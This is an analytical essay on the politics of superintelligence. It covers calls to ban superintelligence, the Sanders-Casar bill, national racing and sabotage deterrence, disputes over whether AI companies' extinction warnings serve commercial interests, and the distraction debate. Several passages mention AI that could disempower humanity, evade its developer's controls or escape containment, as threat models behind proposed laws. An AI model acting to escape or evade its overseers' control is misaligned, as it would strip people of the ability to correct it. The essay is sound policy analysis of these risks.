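The best-known call for a ban came on 22 October 2025. The Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the systems controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

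In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) names signatories from well outside computer science, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The statement's introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security and extinction, so a signatory could care about only one of these and need not fear extinction.

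The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how small the remaining risk would have to be and what to do about a country that refused to join. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk of everyone dying should be "very low", though not zero. Another signatory might insist on something close to proof. This vagueness probably helped the organizers gather such a varied group, but a legislator would have to settle all three questions before writing a law.

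Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". He has a point, since medicines regulators also forbid a product until its makers have shown that it is safe. But those regulators restrict only the sale of a drug, while the statement would forbid the development of superintelligence. Its second condition, that the public wants the technology, has no equivalent in medicines regulation and would let the public keep the ban in place even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe.

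The institute released a poll alongside the statement to show that the public already agreed. In the poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is decent evidence of support for the first condition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5% supported current unregulated development, but someone who wants more regulation may also want their country to develop superintelligence first.

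### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, has proposed legislation in response to the warnings. In March 2026 he drafted the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its first formal finding is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. In September, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

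Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

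Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The sponsors also quoted promises by OpenAI and Meta to halt development if they could no longer keep their systems safe, and a similar commitment Anthropic had made in 2023. Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to these commitments.

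The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system could meet the definition by equalling people at many tasks without far exceeding them at any. Models already on sale might qualify, depending on which people and tasks count. The bill also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the warnings describe.

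The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. One of the six characteristics is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that today's models can do both. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have.

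He also objects that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection is weaker. Governments restrict explosives before anyone sets them off, and in I. J. Good's argument the danger begins when machines can design better machines, so a ban that waited for finished superintelligence would come too late. The problem is that the traits are so broad that people who think they are voting to stop a future technology might ban a current one. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" that would cover only AI that builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

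On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". The speech contained every component of a securitizing move. He said AI threatened the "very future existence of the human race", a phrase in the headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), and he asked for "immediate and bold action" to ban superintelligence. He also talked about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry". That reasoning assumes that a mistaken ban would do little harm, which opponents of a ban deny.

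The declaration had no legal force, since only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Axios commented in September that even if the effort failed, it showed Sanders believed in "an audience hungry for much more aggressive policymaking on AI" (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In the theory's terms, the audience that could authorize the ban has not yet accepted it.

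### What a ban has to assume

Someone who accepts the warning completely could still oppose a ban in one country, because others might carry on. Suppose that if American companies continue, the chance of catastrophe is *p*. If they stop, there is a chance *q* that someone else builds superintelligence, and a chance *r* that this other version ends in catastrophe. The ban lowers the risk only if

*q* × *r* < *p*

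If *p* is 10% and *r* is 20% for a less careful developer, the ban helps only if *q* is below 50%. A treaty would help by lowering *q*, and a delay could help by lowering *r* if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems.

Sanders and Casar recognize the problem, since their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad. But the domestic ban would not wait for those agreements, so it depends on the premise that other countries are far enough behind, or willing enough to stop, for the United States to stop first.

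Countries would also need to trust each other's promises, so a treaty depends on verification. Biological weapons offer a mixed precedent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Inspectors for an AI treaty would have to find large data centres, which are hard to hide, and also work out what the computers inside were doing. If developers learned to build superintelligence with much less computing power, inspectors would have far more places to search.

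### Racing for superintelligence, or sabotaging it

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later founded an AI investment firm, also expects AI to become powerful enough to decide the future, but he worries about who will have it. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, he wants to protect the "free world" and presents the United States as its representative, under threat from rivals such as China. Leicht writes that the essay treats the nationalization of advanced AI as inevitable.

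The case for a national race depends on two premises that the case for a ban does not need. The first is that the rival will build superintelligence unless someone else gets there first, so that *q* is close to 100%. The second is that the winner could control it. If nobody could, the outcome would be equally disastrous whichever country built it. Racing can also increase the winner's own risk. Suppose again that a careful American project has a 10% risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one has 20%. If haste raises the American risk to 20%, an American win would not make catastrophe any less likely than a Chinese one.

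A government could still have a reason to win the race, because if humanity survives, it might matter a great deal which government holds such power. But the referent object of that argument is a nation or a group of nations instead of humanity. Politicians who use a warning of extinction to support a race need to say which danger they mean, because measures against Chinese domination could make extinction more likely.

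A third response comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), Alexandr Wang (then the head of the AI company Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (of the Center for AI Safety). As Leicht describes it, the paper proposes something like the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. The great powers would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to a destabilizing superintelligence, and each would hold back because it expected sabotage from the others. If this worked, it would have much the same effect as a ban, without requiring a treaty or trust between rivals.

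The strategy would also work only if governments knew how close their rivals were to superintelligence, sabotage set a project back by more than a few weeks, and the victim gave up instead of retaliating or moving its computers underground. Judging a rival's progress is harder than seeing a missile launch. Nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because neither side has to do anything as long as the other does not attack. Under this strategy, a government might have to attack a rival in peacetime because of what the rival's engineers were about to build. The possibility of such an attack is supposed to keep the peace, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list an attack on another country's data centres among the worst consequences of treating AI as a national threat.

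Leicht's main objection is that the strategy assumes national security agencies will soon have a leading role in AI, when it should argue for this. He also points out that Wang's company had recently won a major defence contract for AI. The contract is a reason to check the strategy's argument carefully, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

### Which measures are exceptional

A measure can depart from normal politics in how people decide on it or in how severe it is. The two often come apart.

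| Measure | How people decide on it | How severe it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on training and test results | Published rules, open to challenge in court | Mild, with equivalents for medicines and aircraft |
| Federal approval before deployment | Legislation | Strict, but drug companies face the same rule |
| Permanent ban with prison sentences | Legislation | Extreme, with penalties like those for nuclear weapons |
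| National project on the Manhattan model | Largely in secret | Great, if the state takes over private companies |
| Sabotage of foreign projects | In secret, by a few officials | Extreme, with a risk of war |

Reporting and approval are ordinary regulation. Casar argued for them by complaining that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and people can accept that comparison without believing that AI threatens human extinction. Sabotaging foreign projects is exceptional in both respects, and a secret national project probably is too.

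The proposed ban is harder to classify. Its penalties are extraordinary, and few laws make it a crime to possess software because of what it could lead to. But Sanders is asking Congress to debate and vote on the ban, and courts could review it afterwards. If securitization means escaping the usual procedures, his "national emergency" is a securitizing move only in its language. Following those procedures is an important difference from the race and from sabotage, because voters could see what they were losing under a ban and elect people to repeal it.

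Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that AI would probably have to be securitized before a government could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. That seems too strong as a general rule, since governments license every civil airliner and nuclear power station under ordinary law. But nuclear licensing grew out of a secret wartime weapons programme, so exceptional measures can become ordinary with time.

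Mild rules can also rest on exceptional powers. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on the training and testing of their largest models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly consider this normal politics, but Biden imposed the requirement through the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Congress never voted on the reporting rules, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

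## Whether the warnings serve the companies that issue them

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI warn that superintelligence could end humanity, even as their companies try to build it. Critics offer two commercial explanations. The first is that the warnings serve as advertising, because a technology dangerous enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to buy or invest in. The second is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. On this account, the warnings frighten legislators into writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

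People often accuse AI companies of using warnings both as advertising and for regulatory capture. Advertising is aimed at customers and investors and needs no new law, whereas capture depends on persuading legislators, usually to pass a strict one. Evidence of advertising is therefore not evidence of capture. A warning might also raise a company's share price without anyone having planned it.

### Danger as a sales pitch

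The finance columnist Matt Levine keeps pointing out that "my technology might end the world" is a very good sales pitch for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Karpf (2026) notes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. The pitch works only if listeners infer that a dangerous technology is powerful, that its power is useful to a business, and that this particular company will profit from it. The second inference is the weakest, because a technology such as nerve gas can be powerful without being useful to a business. The company must also gain more from impressed investors than it loses from frightened customers and politicians who want to shut it down.

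The idea that warnings about a product can advertise it owes much to the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who in 2021 coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He had in mind writers who accept a company's boasts but present them as bad news, such as critics of social media who took the platforms' word for how well they could manipulate users. Vinsel was mainly describing outsiders who helped companies by accident, whereas the claim about superintelligence is that companies advertise themselves by issuing the warnings. But if such warnings work as advertising, they should do so whoever gives them, including MIRI, the nonprofit that wants AI development halted.

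O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the fullest version of the claim in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. He argues that stories about superintelligence justify "astronomical valuations" for companies without a reliable way to make money. Investors may stop asking about ordinary business results if they believe a firm is building humanity's last invention. O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. He also argues that the warnings turn executives into "reluctant guardians", the only people responsible enough to handle what they are making, so each company can present its speed as caution.

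O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's purpose "was never about saving humanity". The episode shows that commercial interests prevailed over a board with the formal power to restrain them. It hardly shows that anyone invented the warnings to make money, because people who sincerely believed them could also have lost to a large investor.

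Another problem with the explanation of Microsoft's investment is that a promise of superintelligence can attract investors without any mention of extinction. Supporting the advertising claim would require comparing investors who hear only about a system's abilities with investors who are also told that the system might kill them. O'Sullivan offers no such comparison. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, became the world's most valuable company in 2025 under a chief executive, Jensen Huang, who publicly dismissed such warnings. Companies evidently don't need to raise alarm to reach an enormous valuation, though doing so might still help a company that sells models instead of chips.

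Anthropic's planned public share sale provides some more direct evidence. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) describes a 335-page prospectus, with roughly 100 pages about risks. MIT Technology Review called the company's public messaging a master class in "narrative capture". In the same month, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, told bankers and economists at an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun.

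Risk disclosures in a company's filing are weak evidence that it uses warnings to sell its products, because American securities law requires companies to disclose the risks they face. Anthropic disclosed that its own position on safety could hurt it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes its concern about "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger to prevent lawsuits, so the passage doesn't establish that the warnings did Anthropic more harm than good, but it does suggest that the company saw a downside. Clark's remark fits the advertising claim better, but it promotes the technology by describing its progress, which someone could do without a warning.

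### Rules that only large firms can meet

Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in public about capture in the summer of 2025. Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an outrageous lie. That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

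Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, sets out the accusation in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compares Anthropic to makers of patented drugs who design an approval process so expensive that nobody could bring a cheap generic copy to market. He argues that the independent safety tests in Amodei's programme, backed by a federal power to block models that fail them, would suppress open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The programme's mandatory compliance rules, he says, would burden small firms, since Anthropic can pay people to follow them and "a ten-person start-up cannot", and its export controls on chips would hold back China.

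The part about compliance depends on costs that do not shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $20 million, which would probably close. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, however, no company it covers pays more than 2%.

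SB 53 and the draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, both contain such exemptions. The federal draft limits the term "frontier developer" by revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so Miller's ten-person start-up would be exempt unless it had very high revenue. Companies just above the threshold would not be exempt, and they may be the rivals that an incumbent most wants to stop, but 2% of revenue is a modest barrier.

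Even with these exemptions, companies could capture regulation in a subtler way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. A law that requires what the largest companies already do costs them almost nothing, and it lets them say that the government has dealt with the problem. The same pattern would appear whether companies had shaped the laws, legislators had compromised, or legislators had copied the only practices that anyone had tried.

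Miller's argument about open models is stronger than his argument about paperwork, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw dangerous models would therefore restrict open models most. Anthropic would gain from such a rule, but someone with no shares in Anthropic could also favour it for safety reasons. Miller's argument about chips is the weakest. He complains that export controls led China to build a chip industry that now competes with America's. If so, the controls were a poor policy, but they were also a poor way to protect an American company from competition.

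O'Sullivan thinks the warnings serve companies that want "minimal regulation", whereas Miller thinks they serve a company that wants a great deal of it. Both could be right about different companies or different laws. But a critic who counts every lobbying position as proof of self-interest is no longer testing the accusation. Testing it requires cases in which safety and profit call for different policies.

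### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the widely read blogger Scott Alexander argues that the commercial explanations are all "clearly false". He begins with experts who have no company to promote, citing a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023, the year that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried, although he runs a $3 billion AI company.

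Alexander's examples of unaffiliated experts who share the fear of superintelligence are good evidence that the companies did not make it up. They are weaker evidence for his further claim that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them, since he gives examples from each group but no rates. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, because he worked for Google until he resigned. And a company could still promote the fear because doing so helps its business, even if independent experts agree that the danger is real.

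Alexander then argues that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei, who did not then work in the technology industry, discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared a race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped that they could cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

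Altman similarly warned in February 2015, about ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

This makes it very unlikely that Amodei faked the belief to sell shares 13 years later. But early sincerity doesn't guarantee that a present proposal is neutral. Someone who honestly fears superintelligence still has to choose among a licensing system, a treaty, a liability law and a ban, and a chief executive may be persuaded by whichever his company could operate under. The belief may even make this easier, because a person convinced that careless rivals would kill everyone has a moral reason to want his own company to win, and he would nearly always act the same way for financial reasons.

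Alexander finally argues that such plots, if they were real, "would be incredibly dumb". This seems at least partly right. A company that only wanted to impress customers could show them what its product does. Bernie Sanders used the companies' own words to argue for a ban with prison sentences, a result few companies would want from their marketing. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

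But people do carry out foolish plans, and a plan may not look foolish at the start. Few executives in 2023 can have expected a bill like Sanders's. More importantly, the warnings could work as advertising without a plot. Executives who sincerely warn of danger may notice that this impresses investors and feel no need to correct them. Alexander refutes the theory that the companies invented the danger, but not the more modest view that they benefit from talking about it and choose their proposals accordingly.

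### Believing the speaker and refusing the proposal

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, holds roughly that modest view. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is his reply to "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development. Karpf writes of Amodei, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", but he thinks Amodei should not decide how to regulate AI. He thinks Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and that the company would revise them whenever they got in its way. He also writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

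Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose huge fines. Evaluators whom a company invites and can ask to leave are more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Pay makes the problem worse, because Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, and an evaluator who earns as much probably depends on people who have invested in the company.

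This objection holds even if Amodei is honest, which makes it more useful than an argument about his character. It also suggests a remedy, which is for the government to appoint and pay the evaluators. Karpf is less convincing when he says that every proposal benefits Anthropic. A general slowdown would preserve the leading company's advantage, but it would also delay revenue from better models, and outside monitors might find something embarrassing.

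In his newsletter, Karpf adds that people can be sincere and still be wrong. He considers "practically the entire AI safety community" part of the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, which he likens to Scientology, and says its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. His generalization is too sweeping, and calling people a cult doesn't answer their arguments, though a closed circle of friends can certainly produce confident mistakes. Most of the researchers in Alexander's survey qualified for it by presenting papers at large AI conferences, which doesn't require belonging to any movement.

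Karpf also admits a problem with his own remedy, which is that he wants the government to regulate AI but thinks the Trump administration would do it terribly. He therefore puts his hopes in local fights against data centres and the bursting of a financial bubble. Anthropic's lobbyists seem to have had a similar worry about the administration, though it led to different results.

### Anthropic's draft bill

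On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would examine each laboratory, which could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

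Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or any standards to meet. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

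The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, much as the FRONTIER Act would, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers its provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. But Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

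Under the strategy that Sacks and Miller describe, Anthropic would have asked for expensive licences and a strong regulator, but it asked for cheap evaluators and a weak regulator. The draft therefore counts against the theory that Anthropic uses fear to burden small rivals with regulation. It fits a different kind of capture, in which a company's warning creates demand for a law and the company then supplies a mild one that displaces anything stricter. OpenAI may have had a similar aim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's own framework sets out the overriding of state law in far more detail than the tests and thresholds on which the rest of the framework depends.

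The draft also conflicts with the warnings. Requiring proof of an imminent risk makes sense if there are signs beforehand, but Amodei and his colleagues warn of a danger that might appear without any.

On a more sympathetic reading, Anthropic may sincerely believe in the danger and still want judges to check the officials. Hashim says that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought that it feared enforcement against itself more than a lack of enforcement against everyone. This would explain the court's role, but not why evaluators should certify themselves or why the judge should hear only about the costs of blocking a model.

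Anthropic's account of the draft also changed. In October, a spokesperson said that the draft represented proposals the company had been making since June and called them "sensible policies". Anthropic's head of federal affairs then conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft is poor evidence of his own motives, though it does help show what a company's lobbyists write without close supervision.

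The overriding of state law is only partly a reversal. Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI rules in June 2025, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. But he asked for federal transparency rules instead, and the draft contains federal rules, though weak ones.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a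 week.

The Center for AI Safety also organized the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The 2026 signatories include the president of MIRI, Nate Soares, and the philosopher Huw Price, who defends taking the danger seriously. So people who believe the warning are accusing a company of exploiting it, which is hard to explain if the whole subject is a corporate plot. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed too, presumably for other reasons. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

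The signatories accuse Anthropic of advertising its caution as a sign of trustworthiness, whereas O'Sullivan makes the more usual claim that companies advertise danger as a sign of power. Caution is more plausible as marketing, since a bank or hospital has an obvious reason to prefer a careful supplier. It also helps a company hire researchers who would refuse to work for a careless one.

As evidence, the organizers said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, and that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. If the company did tell investors that, it was promoting a process that it says could escape human control. That comes closer to the advertising claim than anything O'Sullivan cites, though the selling point is still the ability and not the danger. Dropping the commitments fits Karpf's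 prediction that such safety promises would not hold. Neither fact shows whether anyone at Anthropic was insincere. Amodei defends the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for everyone, and he could sincerely believe that even if it is wrong.

Having Fields medallists and law professors as signatories adds little evidence about motive, because their expertise gives them no insight into boardroom decisions. A few signatories also compete with Anthropic or profit from open models. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download.

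### The delayed model

Twelve days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Some headlines wrongly described this as a pause in the model's release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. He described six weeks as "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

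*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei asked for a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait.

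If a lead is worth three months, giving up six weeks of it is a real sacrifice, and a company that used its warnings purely as advertising would have no reason to make it. The delay is therefore some evidence that the warnings affect what Anthropic does, though it would be stronger evidence if the delay were longer or if someone other than Anthropic decided when to end it. The company also waited until it had raised $81 billion from investors. An innocent explanation for the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is that a company falls behind if it waits alone but not if its rivals wait too. But a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible would make the same choice.

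Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed up 15.9%. The rise fits the advertising claim, since it followed the company's announcement that its next model needed more safety work, but it could have had other causes. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown, but they could have excited investors even without Amodei's statement. Shareholders may also have thought that a careful company was less likely to face lawsuits or a ban. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, and new shares often move sharply.

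Even if the announcement caused the whole rise, that wouldn't show that Amodei intended it, since he could have expected the price to fall. Six weeks after the leaked draft, he was also asking for mandatory tests by government agencies or by organizations they license, which is clearly better than letting evaluators certify themselves. He may have yielded to criticism, or he may have wanted this all along and not read his company's text.

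### What a motive can and cannot settle

People who dismiss the warnings have motives too. Nvidia sells more chips if companies build data centres quickly, and export controls, which Amodei supports, keep it from selling its best chips in China. Sacks and Marc Andreessen made their careers as venture capitalists investing in the sort of companies that strict rules might slow. Anyone who rejects Amodei's warning because Anthropic could profit from it should reject Huang's reassurance for the same reason. But financial ties don't always predict what people say. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Huang had an interest in the success of a company whose chief executive he had mocked. Nonprofits have financial interests as well, since MIRI and the Center for AI Safety depend on donors who take the danger seriously.

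Motive matters when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a senator starts with a 5% estimate that the danger is serious. If a company has a 90% chance of issuing a warning when the danger is serious and a 30% chance when it is not, a warning should raise her estimate to about 14%. If the chance is 90% in either case, because warning serves the company's interests, her estimate should stay at 5%. She has no reason to lower it, since the company's motive does not make the danger less likely.

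The same calculation applies to Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. If he would call the fears exaggerated whether or not they were, his saying so should not change her estimate. She would then have to examine the reasons each side gives, such as test results or arguments about whether anyone could control such a system.

Statements are more credible when the speaker gives something up to make them, as with the warnings that Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon gave after resigning, though people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. A senator would learn more from an announcement that went against the speaker's interests and included new facts, such as Nvidia publishing test results that supported selling fewer chips, or MIRI publishing results that made its own work unnecessary.

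## Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Many people who study the damage AI already does think that warnings about superintelligence make that damage harder to stop. In an essay for Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender cite management software that deprives workers of wages they are owed and the spread of hate speech in languages other than English. They want the public to focus on such harms instead of on the end of humanity. Such appeals usually rest on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to AI's current harms.

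The best-known version of this argument is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quote the headline in *Nature and the Machines*, an earlier version of Price's reply. The editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

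### What the hypothesis assumes

The distraction hypothesis assumes that attention is limited, that worry about extinction and worry about present harms compete for it, and that the warnings shift it toward extinction. Few people would deny the first premise. The second is less certain, because the time someone spends thinking about extinction might otherwise have gone to football or taxes, and hearing about one danger of a technology may make people more curious about its other dangers.

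Price and Connelly think it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. That is a good reply if the claim is about individuals, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Price and Connelly's better argument is that the dangers are connected. If addictive algorithms contribute to a mental health crisis, for example, people will find it harder to deal with every other threat.

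Calling the warnings a distraction also implies that they deserve less attention than the harms they displace. People who put the risk of extinction at 10% would welcome a shift of attention that people who think the risk imaginary would object to. Evidence can show whether attention shifted, but judging whether the shift was justified requires an estimate of how large the risks are.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument more elaborately. On their account, critics attribute four effects to talk of existential risk:

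- Hype and investment increase.
- Executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer the discussion towards the future.
- Politicians write bills about future AI.

A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the premise or for the effects themselves. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the alarm and the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI investment in one year. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks and signed several on deepfakes and other fake content.

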